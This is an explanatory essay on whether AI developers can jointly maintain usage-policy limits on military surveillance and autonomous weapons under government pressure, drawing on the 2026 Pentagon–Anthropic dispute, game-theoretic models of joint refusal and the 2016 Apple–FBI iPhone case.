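# Can AI companies jointly hold safety-motivated usage policies under government pressure?

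## Usage policies, government demands and joint refusal

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules on how customers may use them. Some of these rules forbid uses that governments want, mostly in weapons and surveillance, and governments can press companies to drop the rules. Because several companies sell models of roughly similar ability, whether one company keeps such a rule depends heavily on what its rivals do.

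Suppose a defence ministry buys AI models from four competing companies, all of which forbid mass surveillance of the country's own residents. The ministry writes to each company separately, asking for a new contract that allows every lawful use and for an answer by the end of the month. Each company must decide without knowing how the others will answer. If all four refuse, the ministry must give up the prohibited use, build its own model, or use powers that ordinary buyers lack. If one accepts, the ministry gets what it asked for, and the other three have turned down money to keep a limit that now applies only to their own products.

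In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made roughly this demand of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Google and OpenAI employees responded in an open letter that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Their argument is probably too hopeful, because a company that knows its rivals are refusing also knows that it could become the only seller by agreeing.

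Defection here means accepting a demand that other companies are refusing. The term implies no moral judgement, and the defecting company may have the better argument. A company is a replaceable supplier if the state loses little when it refuses, because a rival can provide the same thing. Replaceability is a matter of degree. For example, a senior official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Anthropic's model quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

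### What a usage policy is, and where a limit can sit

A usage policy, or "acceptable use policy", is a company's contractually binding set of rules on what customers may do with its model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counts 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. With that much variety, two companies that both "ban surveillance" may not be banning the same thing, which would make it harder for them to defend a shared limit.

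Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids customers to develop weapons or targeting software, or to track people's movements and communications without their consent. It also covers people who use Anthropic's model, Claude, through a cloud provider or reseller. However, Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it judges that the remaining safeguards are adequate. By January 2026, the version it had written for the Pentagon's platform suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That version still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A company's red lines are uses like these two, which it says it will not permit for any customer,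 and they make a much shorter list than the public policy.

The obvious place for a company to limit use is its contract with the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms (2024) incorporated its usage policy by reference, let the company update the policy, and required customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. Such clauses may be weak in practice. In a legal analysis of AI terms of use, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms through financial penalties or court orders. They suspect that developers have good reason not to try. Terms are even harder to enforce against a government. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that ordinary US procurement rules typically require a contractor to keep performing during a dispute and seek money afterwards, when the use it objected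 to has already happened.

A developer can also train the model to refuse a request when it arrives, so that nobody has to read a contract or monitor use. But models sometimes still do what their developers tried to train out of them. Refusals are also blunt, because the model sees very little of the situation around a request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and that Anthropic had to work with the government on a fix.

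Providers can also monitor how customers use the model, with software that flags or blocks suspicious requests and staff who can suspend an account. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection available, at least in theory, because they can stop a use before it happens. But they require the provider to see how the model is being used, and on a military network it may see nothing. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, and the court described the company's usage policy for military work as a "purely contractual" limit. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the company runs its own safety software in the cloud and keeps the right to update it.

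Finally, limits could be set by law, which binds every supplier and the government too. No company could then win a contract by offering looser terms than the statute allows. But little law governs military AI. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not backed by statute. Rosen sees company usage policies as an attempt to fill that gap, and a poor substitute for proper rules.

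An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further contractual limits. Its effect on training and monitoring is less clear. In a January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered such language into the department's AI contracts and also called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads the second phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department would object to a model that declines a lawful military request as much as to a contract that forbids it.

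### The state as customer and as sovereign

A government that wants a usage limit removed can stop buying from the company that imposes it. Both sides in the 2026 dispute accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude and find another vendor, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A company deciding whether to refuse is probably thinking about later contracts as well as the current one. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four companies were worth up to $200 million each, but *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the department's annual budget at $1 trillion, with $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

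The government has a serious case as a customer. A senior official told Axios that what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon is often a grey area, and that the military cannot negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have a model unexpectedly block one. The complaint is also about authority, since elected governments, unlike chief executives, answer to voters for military decisions.

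The companies' case starts from their knowledge of the product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The first claim is a supplier's warning about what its product can do, which any buyer might want to hear. The second is a political judgement about where the law falls short, and the government's objection to private rule-making is stronger against it.

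Unlike other customers, a government can legislate, order a company to supply it, and shut the company out of business well beyond the contract in dispute. In 2026, US officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which they said could compel the company to provide its model without the restrictions. They also threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain national security procurement. In August 2026, a court held that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The ruling covered one of the two statutes under which the government had designated the company, and the challenge under the other went to a federal appeals court.

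Joint refusal weakens a government customer's threat to leave, but not a government's power to order companies to supply it. The threat depends on another seller being available, so it has little force if every capable seller refuses. A government can order four companies to supply it as easily as one. A joint refusal that succeeds commercially may therefore just move the dispute to courts and legislatures.

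In practice the two kinds of pressure overlap, because punishing one supplier also shows the others what could happen if they refuse. Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that, as someone involved in the dispute conceded, confronting Anthropic also helped shape what the other three companies would expect in their own negotiations.

### Refusal, legal support and disclosure

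AI companies under government pressure can jointly refuse to allow the use the government wants, defend a rival's legal rights, or tell the public what the government has asked for. These are different kinds of solidarity, not stronger and weaker forms of one kind. They differ in how much they require a company to give up, and differ greatly in how much damage one company's absence does.

Refusing the use costs a sale, possibly a whole line of business, and one capable rival can make the sacrifice pointless by accepting.

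A company gives up much less by supporting a rival's legal rights. It usually does so through an amicus brief, a legal argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. A brief from two companies is still useful if a third stays out. A company can even defend a rival while taking that rival's business. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and, in the same post, said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. OpenAI has reason to oppose the designation whatever it thinks of the contract terms, because the government could later use the same power against it.

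Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, joined civil-liberties organisations in backing Anthropic through a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al., 2026). Employees of rival companies also backed Anthropic in court, but Fortune (2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity, so their support does not commit their employers.

Companies have an established way to disclose one kind of government demand, the demand for user data. They publish transparency reports, which regularly count how many of these demands they receive and comply with. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) lists reports on government requests from OpenAI and Anthropic for the second half of 2025, and pages on the subject from Google, Microsoft and Meta. One company's report keeps most of its value even if a competitor publishes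 nothing.

But a count of data requests would not show that a ministry had asked for a usage limit to be removed. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks, the parties' own statements and litigation to learn of such requests. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Many were heavily redacted, and the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment.

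So amicus briefs are poor evidence that the same companies would turn down a contract. Companies can be good at publishing statistics and still be unable to refuse anything together. Public silence is also poor evidence that they would accept a demand, since they might all decline a use, each for its own reasons, without publicly mentioning the demand or each other.

### Agreed and parallel refusal

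A joint refusal occurs when several companies decline the same government demand. The refusal is agreed if they promised each other to decline, and parallel if each decided on its own.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, advises that any company may on its own refuse to do business with another, but that an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular customer may be an illegal boycott, especially if the group has market power. The FTC's example involves price-fixing, which is quite different from a shared ban on autonomous weapons, but a general counsel who read the guidance would still hesitate to discuss a joint refusal with a competitor.

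Companies that refuse in parallel avoid the problem of an agreement, but each has to guess what the others will do. None has promised anything, so any of them can change course without notice. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by stating their positions publicly, and some have. OpenAI, for example, wrote that several other leading developers "generally" shared its red lines. A rival can learn something about OpenAI's opinions from that statement, but much less about which contract OpenAI will sign, because companies with the same red line can disagree about what wording protects it.

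### What counts as holding

A company's usage limit holds if it still applies to a government's agencies after that government has pressed the company to change it, and if someone outside the government can enforce it. A joint refusal holds if every company whose model could do the job has a limit that holds. It fails when one of these companies accepts and the government no longer needs the others, whether or not they also accept. One company's limit can therefore survive after the joint refusal fails. In 2026, Anthropic kept its two red lines while seven other companies, according to the Pentagon's account in the Miami Herald, agreed to "any lawful use".

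A company can also weaken a refusal without changing its written policy. It may keep a ban on domestic surveillance but let the government decide what the ban covers, or hand over control of the software that would enforce it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relayed a report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage". If that is right, the number of companies that profess a red line will overstate how many have one in force.

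Enforceability is a demanding requirement. Anthropic's restrictions on military work meet it only weakly, because the company could neither observe nor enforce them by technical means. The requirement is also not neutral between companies and governments, because officials who complain of a private veto are objecting to exactly the kind of limit that a company can enforce against an army. But a weaker test would count promises that nobody can check, and almost any joint refusal would pass it.

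Earlier disputes between governments and technology companies offer some evidence on how rivals behave under pressure. In the disputes over encryption, several competitors faced similar demands at once, but the state was mostly acting as a lawmaker over products for the general public, whereas an army buying AI is itself the user. In the Apple–FBI case of 2016, rivals backed a company that refused a government demand, but only Apple could have met that demand. Competitors also formed coalitions to campaign openly for permission to publish figures in surveillance transparency reports, but no company loses a sale by asking for that permission.

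## Why one company's acceptance can end a joint refusal

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A simple game theory model shows how rival companies can lose a limit they all want to keep. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of any real contract.

### Four companies and one contract

Suppose N companies can each supply what the state wants, and all of them currently forbid that use. As long as they all refuse, each company gains b per period. This is the value it places on nobody supplying the use, for example because it keeps customers' trust or believes it is preventing harm. The state offers a contract worth v per period, split equally among the companies that accept. If even one company accepts, the state gets what it wants, every company loses b, and those still refusing get nothing.

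Let N = 4, b = 60 and v = 200. A company's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of its three rivals accept.

| Rivals that accept | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 67 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

Accepting pays more in every row. A company gets 200 instead of 60 by accepting if it expects its rivals to refuse, and a share of the contract instead of nothing if it expects some of them to accept. So all four accept and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by all refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if nobody does.

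The dilemma arises whenever b is between v/N and v, here 50 and 200. If b were below 50, the companies would be better off all accepting. If it were above 200, no company would accept even as the only seller. In between, a company may sincerely prefer keeping the limit to getting a quarter of the contract, yet still defect because it reasons that its refusal protects nobody once a rival has signed.

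"Better off" refers only to the companies. The same dilemma helps customers when it makes it hard for sellers to keep prices high together. A defence ministry that thinks a limit puts soldiers at risk has a similar reason to want its suppliers' joint refusal to fail, and the payoffs don't show that the ministry is wrong.

### Patience

Companies deal with governments for years, so they can discourage defection. Each company can refuse as long as all the others do, and accept permanently once any of them has accepted. A defector then gets 200 for one period and 50 in every later period, instead of the 60 per period it could have had by continuing to refuse.

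Whether this threat works depends on how much the companies care about later income. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. Refusing forever is worth b/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth v now, plus δ(v/N)/(1 − δ) from all the later periods. Refusing is at least as good if

b/(1 − δ) ≥ v + δ(v/N)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

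δ ≥ (v − b)/(v − v/N) = 140/150 ≈ 0.93.

If a period is a year, a company with a discount rate of about 7% would just meet this condition. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the situation ends. If a company sees a 10% chance each year that a new government or statute will make the limit irrelevant, its δ cannot exceed 0.9, and the threat fails even if the company is perfectly patient.

Slow detection makes a joint refusal harder to sustain. If a defector can sell for two years before its rivals find out, the condition applies to δ² instead of δ, so the companies need a δ of about 0.97.

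The threat also works only if the state will buy from the other companies, since otherwise they can't take a share of the contract. The state can remove the punishment entirely by promising an exclusive, permanent contract to the first company that accepts. Even very patient companies may not sustain a joint refusal. All four accepting from the start is stable at any δ, since no company gains by being the only one to refuse.

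### Penalties

If the state fines every refusing company 20 per period, each company's payoff from joint refusal falls to 40, while its payoff from universal acceptance stays at 50. The fine stands for any penalty on refusers, such as losing unrelated government work.

Once refusing is worth only 40 to each company, the joint refusal fails however patient the companies are. A company that always accepts gets at least 50 whatever its rivals do, because its worst outcome is a four-way split. Its rivals therefore have no threat that would make it settle for 40. A fine of just over 10 would be enough to end the refusal. The threat of a fine may also be easy for the state to make, since if it works there is nobody left to fine.

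Courts can partly undo this. If the companies expect a judge to cancel the fine 60% of the time, the expected fine drops from 20 to 8 and joint refusal yields 52, which is again more than 50. But the companies would need a δ of nearly 0.99, so legal protection can make joint refusal possible and still leave it unlikely.

### More companies, or a demand that only one can meet

With these payoffs, a larger group needs less patience. If there are eight companies and all accept, each gets only 25, so the punishment for defecting is harsher and the required δ falls to 0.80. This assumes that every company still gains 60 from the limit however many rivals it has.

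A larger group is also more likely to include a company that gives in. Companies do not calculate perfectly, and any of them may give in because of a cash shortage or a new chief executive. If each holds out with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then all four hold out with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For eight companies the figure is 0.43. To give a group of eight a 90% chance, each member would have to be almost 99% reliable. These decisions are linked, however, because the same officials and courts affect every company. Companies that tend to hold out or give in together have a better chance of all holding out than these figures suggest.

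This depends on the companies being able to replace each other. If the demand is instead company-specific, as it was for Apple in 2016, a rival that accepts its own version of the demand still can't give the state what only the first company can provide. The first company keeps its 60, and it chooses between that and whatever the state offers it, regardless of what anyone else does. A large enough offer or penalty may still lead it to accept, but a rival's acceptance no longer defeats its refusal. Rivals can also support it in public without giving up a sale.

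### Companies that would refuse if they were sure of the others

Some companies may not want to be the only seller. Suppose that a company which accepts alone faces a backlash from its staff and customers that lowers its payoff by 150, and that the backlash disappears if any rival accepts too. Accepting alone now gives the company 200 − 150 = 50, less than the 60 from joint refusal. The rest of the table does not change.

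A company now does best by refusing if all its rivals refuse, and by accepting if any of them accepts. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. All refusing and all accepting are both stable outcomes, and every company prefers the first. Which one occurs depends on what the companies believe about each other.

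Under these payoffs, a company that thinks its rivals decide independently should refuse only if it is at least about 97% sure that each one will refuse. If it is only 95% sure, it should accept, even though it would prefer that everyone refuse.

Google and OpenAI employees seem to have had an assurance game in mind in their 2026 open letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim as creating "shared understanding and solidarity" among companies that each feared the others would give in. If each company would refuse once it was sure the others would too, shared understanding is the right remedy, and so is a pledge that binds each company only if the rest sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, knowing that its rivals will refuse only makes a company surer of the 200 it gets by accepting.

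Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle strategic conflicts, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A joint refusal to supply an army has features of both. Which game it is depends on the size of the backlash against a company that sells alone. In this example, it is a stag hunt only if the backlash exceeds 140.

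### Experiments on groups that depend on their weakest member

Large groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody gains by defecting. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested this with what economists now call a weakest-link game. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design and results in detail.

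Students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest number.

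| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 72% reached the lowest number within 10 rounds |
| The same people, with high numbers now free of charge | 96% reached the highest number by round 5 |
| The same people, with the charge restored | 84% reached the lowest number within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs | 90% reached the highest number within 7 rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | No clear trend |

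Everyone in the large groups would have earned the most if all had chosen 7, and nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the others. Their choices still ended up near the bottom of the scale. Crawford attributes this to uncertainty about the other players. Choosing 7 makes sense only for someone who expects everyone else to choose 7 too, and that is much safer to assume with one partner than with fifteen.

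The third row matters most for AI companies. The players had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest number when it cost nothing, but they did not keep choosing it once the charge came back. A pledge companies make before any government has asked them to break it resembles the free version of the game, so their record of keeping it may be weak evidence of what they will do under pressure.

These results are limited evidence about AI companies. The players were undergraduates who had a few dollars at stake and could not talk to each other, whereas companies can publish their positions. The results also don't cover group sizes between two and fourteen, and the Pentagon dispute involved four companies. On the other hand, companies face a temptation to defect that the students did not.

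Crawford also describes a version in which the payoff depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Groups of nine then settled at their first median instead of falling to the lowest option. One reluctant member does little damage in such a group, and the same is true when companies publish transparency reports or file amicus briefs.

### How a state can divide the companies

So far the state has made one fixed offer and waited. Economists have studied how a state can do much better by designing its offers.

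*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) models one party, the principal, offering contracts to several agents when each agent's decision to sign affects the others. The principal must give every agent at least what that agent would get by refusing while the others sign. Its profit is therefore the total gain to everyone, minus the sum of what the agents could get by refusing. If each signature makes refusal worse for the remaining agents, the principal has a reason to collect more signatures than would be best for the whole group, because each one reduces what it must offer the others.

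One of Segal's examples is a monopolist that asks buyers to promise not to buy from any new competitor. Each buyer who signs makes it less likely that a competitor will enter the market, which hurts the buyers who did not sign. He also cites voters who sell their votes and workers who promise an employer not to join a union.

In the four-company example, suppose the state makes each company a separate offer instead of offering 200 for them to share. A company that expects the other three to sign gains nothing by refusing, so it will sign for a tiny payment. The state could then get all four signatures for almost no money, even though the limit was worth 240 to the companies together. But this works only if the companies expect each other to sign.

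*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) describes a way around that difficulty. The principal makes one agent an offer so good that accepting is best whatever the others do. It then makes a second agent an offer that is worth accepting given that the first has accepted, and so on. With the numbers above, the state offers the first company 61, which is more than it could get by refusing. The limit is then certain to end, so the state needs to offer each of the others only 1, for a total of 64.

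The state should begin with the company that values the limit least. When agents differ in how much they value a shared good, Chan finds that the principal, here the state, should rank them from the lowest valuation to the highest. If the four companies valued the limit at 20, 40, 80 and 100, the state could open with an offer of 21, however strongly the other three felt. If the least committed company can do the job, the state only has to pay enough to win over that company to break the joint refusal.

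Divide-and-conquer depends on offering the companies different terms. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines the case where the principal has to offer every agent the same contract. In the example, a state under such a rule would have to offer each of the four companies 61 to be sure of them all, for a total of 244 instead of 64. Equal treatment would therefore help the companies if the state wanted all of them, but not if it wanted only one and could stop after the first signature.

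A state can also reward one company while penalising another. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while finalising an agreement with OpenAI, according to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026).

Even perfect coordination may not protect the companies. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) models agents who each gain more from staying free when more of the others are free, and it deliberately rules out coordination failures. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it first makes good offers to several agents at the same time. It then approaches the rest one by one with sharply worse offers, close to the least that any agent could get by refusing.

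If the principal can return to the same agents repeatedly, the agents can sometimes hold out for a while, but Genicot and Ray find that they "must succumb in finite time". More patient agents can hold out longer, and the possible delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Even so, they do clearly worse over the whole period than if they had all stayed free.

This result is more pessimistic than that of the repeated game, where companies patient enough to meet the 0.93 threshold could refuse forever. The difference is probably that the state in the repeated game made one unchanging offer, while Genicot and Ray's principal can adjust its offers to whoever is still holding out. Real governments are somewhere in between, because they can revise their offers, but budgets, elections and procurement rules limit how freely.

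Secrecy can also make it harder for the state to divide the companies. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone sees them, but do not arise when offers are private and an agent who receives an unexpected offer does not revise its beliefs about the others' offers. The strategy depends on a company accepting a poor offer because it believes another has already accepted a good one. So a state that has won over its first company has a reason to announce it, or at least to let it leak. Before any company defects, however, visibility helps the companies watch each other.

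### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company gets nothing from refusing once the limit has ended elsewhere. But some companies would still value refusing, because they do not want to supply the use themselves even if a rival does. Suppose a company values this at m per period. If the other three have already accepted, joining them is worth 50, so the company stays out if m is above 50. If it could instead be the only seller, accepting is worth 200 and refusing is worth 60 + m, so it refuses only if m is above 140.

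A company with moderately strong convictions may therefore keep its own limit after the joint refusal has failed, as Anthropic did in 2026. But its conviction doesn't stop the others from accepting. The joint refusal would be safe only if every capable company had an m above 140, and such companies would hardly need each other's support to refuse.

Employees can put pressure on a company not to accept the government's terms. Fortune reported that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed the open letter, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. A company that depends on a small number of researchers might well give up a contract to keep them. But one prominent resignation, after OpenAI had already made its deal, is weak evidence that employee pressure is anywhere near that strong. The pressure can also vary widely between companies,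 and the state needs only one company to accept, so it can turn to the one where the pressure is weakest.

A company known for keeping its limits may win customers who worry about surveillance but lose those who worry that a supplier will cut them off. Foreign governments might belong to either group.

In the model, the limit also either holds or fails completely. In practice, a rival's product may be worse or arrive a year later, and a refusal that delays the state by a year still achieves something. Companies can also accept in part, for example by allowing a use only after a human has reviewed it. This may preserve some of the limit, but it makes defection harder to spot.

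Finally, the payoffs cover only the companies. Segal warns that his measure of efficiency has no moral force when contracts affect people who are not parties to them, and military AI affects many such people. The model can help predict whether a joint refusal will last, but it can't determine whether the refusal should last.

### Predictions for the cases

If this account is roughly right, disputes between governments and technology companies should show the following patterns.

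- Joint refusals should fail soonest where several companies can meet the same demand. Where only one company can meet it, rivals should be quicker to offer public support, and the result should depend little on what they do.
- A refusal should last longer when companies can quickly see whether a rival has accepted. After the first acceptance, publicity should speed up the others' acceptance instead.
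- Governments should offer the first company to accept better terms than those that follow, and should start with the company that cares least about the limit.
- Penalties for refusing should break up groups that survived the loss of a contract. Even a modest penalty can do this if joint refusal was only slightly better for the companies than universal acceptance.
- Companies should hold out longer where courts can cancel a penalty before it does much damage. Protection from punishment should not be enough on its own, because a rival can still take the contract.

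## The Apple–FBI case of 2016

In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple objected, and many of its competitors supported it in court. The case is probably the best-known example of technology companies jointly opposing a government, but the competitors risked very little by supporting Apple.

### The phone and the order

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out later that day. The FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c. Agents had a warrant to search it, and its owner, the county health department, consented, but nobody knew the passcode. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), the phone's online backups stopped on 19 October. The phone might therefore hold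 the only record of some of Farook's contacts in the six weeks before the attack.

This kind of iPhone can decrypt its files only by combining the passcode with a long secret number that Apple builds into its hardware, so the FBI had to guess the passcode on the phone itself. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, but three features of the phone made guessing slow and risky. On 16 February, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California told Apple to write software that would remove all three, in her *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*.

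| Protection on the phone | What Apple's software had to do |
|---|---|
| After ten wrong guesses, the phone could destroy the material it needs to decrypt its files | Bypass or disable this function, whether or not Farook had it switched on |
| Someone had to type each guess on the screen | Let the FBI send guesses electronically, by cable, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi |
| The phone imposed a growing delay between guesses, up to an hour after the ninth | Add no delay beyond what the hardware itself needs |

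The software would have let the FBI guess passcodes as often and as fast as the hardware allowed, without breaking the encryption. It would have run in the phone's temporary memory, and Apple was to code it with the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could also keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely. Apple had five business days to object if it thought the burden unreasonable.

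Nobody but Apple could write this software, because iPhones run only software with Apple's cryptographic signature, a code that outsiders cannot forge. The government relied on this fact in court, and it also explains much of what Apple's competitors did.

### What each side argued

The government asked for the order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". It relied mainly on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that made the New York Telephone Company help investigators record the numbers dialled in a gambling operation. In that case, the Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the investigators needed its help.

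The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) argued that Apple met each part of this test. Apple had made the phone and still owned its software. Writing code was its ordinary business, and it could ask for reimbursement. The motion also argued that damage to Apple's marketing did not count as a burden. Apple had obeyed many similar orders for phones with older software and had not disputed one until 2015.

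Prosecutors also complained that Apple had designed its products "to allow technology, rather than the law, to control access" to evidence. This complaint has some force, because a warrant is the usual protection against an improper search. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, and the phone's user was dead.

Apple replied that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in court procedure and gives judges no general power to force companies to help the government. It pointed to the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 statute that sets out what help communications companies must give the police. Apple argued that Congress had chosen not to require what the FBI wanted in that statute, and that a court could not require it instead. Apple also claimed that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids, as MacRumors reported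 in *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). In its final brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) added that the government had not shown that it needed Apple's help.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the request concerned only one phone. Prosecutors wrote that it covered "this single iPhone" and that Apple could destroy the software afterwards. Apple replied that the government already had similar applications before other courts (*READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*, BrokeAndBroker.com, 2016). The Manhattan district attorney had said he had 155 to 160 phones he wanted to open, and officials in Sacramento had more than 100. FBI Director James Comey told Congress on 1 March that "of course" the FBI would ask for such help again if the All Writs Act allowed it.

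The government was right that the software would have worked on only one phone, but Apple was right that the legal argument for the order would also apply to other phones and to crimes other than terrorism. One order can also lead to the next. In its motion, the government cited earlier orders against Apple as a reason to grant this one.

Another court soon rejected the government's reading of the Act. On 29 February, in a separate case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to make Apple bypass the passcode on an iPhone. Orenstein (2016) held that the government had not shown that the Act allowed such an order, or that he should grant one even if it did. According to the Justice Department's motion, the court itself, not Apple, first questioned whether it had the power to issue the order. The ruling did not bind the court in California, and the government appealed on 7 March.

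### What Apple's supporters signed

Apple (2016) published a list of more than a dozen amicus briefs in its favour. Seventeen companies, including Twitter, Airbnb, LinkedIn, eBay and Reddit, signed one of them. They called the government's demand a "dangerous precedent", as MacRumors reported in *Twitter, eBay, Airbnb, Reddit and More Officially Supporting Apple in FBI Fight* (2016).

Fifteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Cisco and Yahoo, signed another amicus brief supporting Apple. They wrote that they "often compete vigorously with Apple" but "here speak with one voice", according to BuzzFeed News' *Snapchat, Google, Facebook, And Microsoft Come To Apple's Defense*. AT&T and Intel filed separate briefs.

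The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Internet Association and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also filed a brief, along with three smaller companies. Four more trade associations, including BSA and TechNet, filed another. Membership in these groups overlapped heavily. Google, which had also signed the fifteen-company brief, belonged to all three associations behind the first one, as AFP noted in *Tech rivals join Apple's legal fight against FBI* (2016). Samsung, which sold competing phones, belonged to one of the associations but is not on Apple's list as an individual signer. The number of briefs therefore overstates how many companies decided to take a position.

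The signers asked a judge to cancel the order against Apple. The fifteen companies rejected the claim that the law lets the government "commandeer a company's own engineers" to weaken its products. That position is about what the law allows, so a company can hold it and still obey a court that disagrees.

The companies also stressed that they cooperated with the police. The fifteen said that together they answered tens of thousands of law enforcement requests a year, and Digital Commerce 360 reported that they said they had no interest in protecting lawbreakers. According to Digital Trends, companies that signed another joint brief were willing to help when requests came through established legal methods. None of these accounts reports a promise to refuse a similar order.

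The trade associations supporting Apple came closest to discussing what companies would do if they received an order like Apple's. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's *Brief of Amici Curiae AVG Technologies, the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2016) makes three legal arguments, about the reach of the All Writs Act, the limits in the 1994 statute, and the unfairness of issuing such orders before the company has had a chance to respond. In explaining the danger of a government win, the associations predicted that smaller companies would "quickly cave" to avoid being held in contempt of court.

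The case did not test any commitment by Apple either. Prosecutors accused Apple of repudiating a court order, but the order allowed Apple to object, and it did so on time. The case ended before Apple had to choose between obeying a final ruling and defying it. Lavabit, an encrypted email service that filed its own brief in support of Apple, had faced a similar choice. Its founder shut the service down in 2013 during a dispute with the US government over access to its data.

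### Why support was cheap

The FBI's demand was specific to Apple. Google could not have opened Farook's phone for the FBI, because it could not sign software for an iPhone. There was also no contract for a rival to win, since the FBI wanted to get into a phone it already had and was not choosing between phone makers.

The companies also had their own reasons to want Apple to win. If a court could order Apple to remove security features, it could probably order the same of Google or Microsoft, and the fifteen companies argued that such features were part of what defined their products. Filing a brief in Apple's case took fairly little effort and let them defend their own products before any of them received an order, so they faced no temptation to defect, in the terms of the earlier model.

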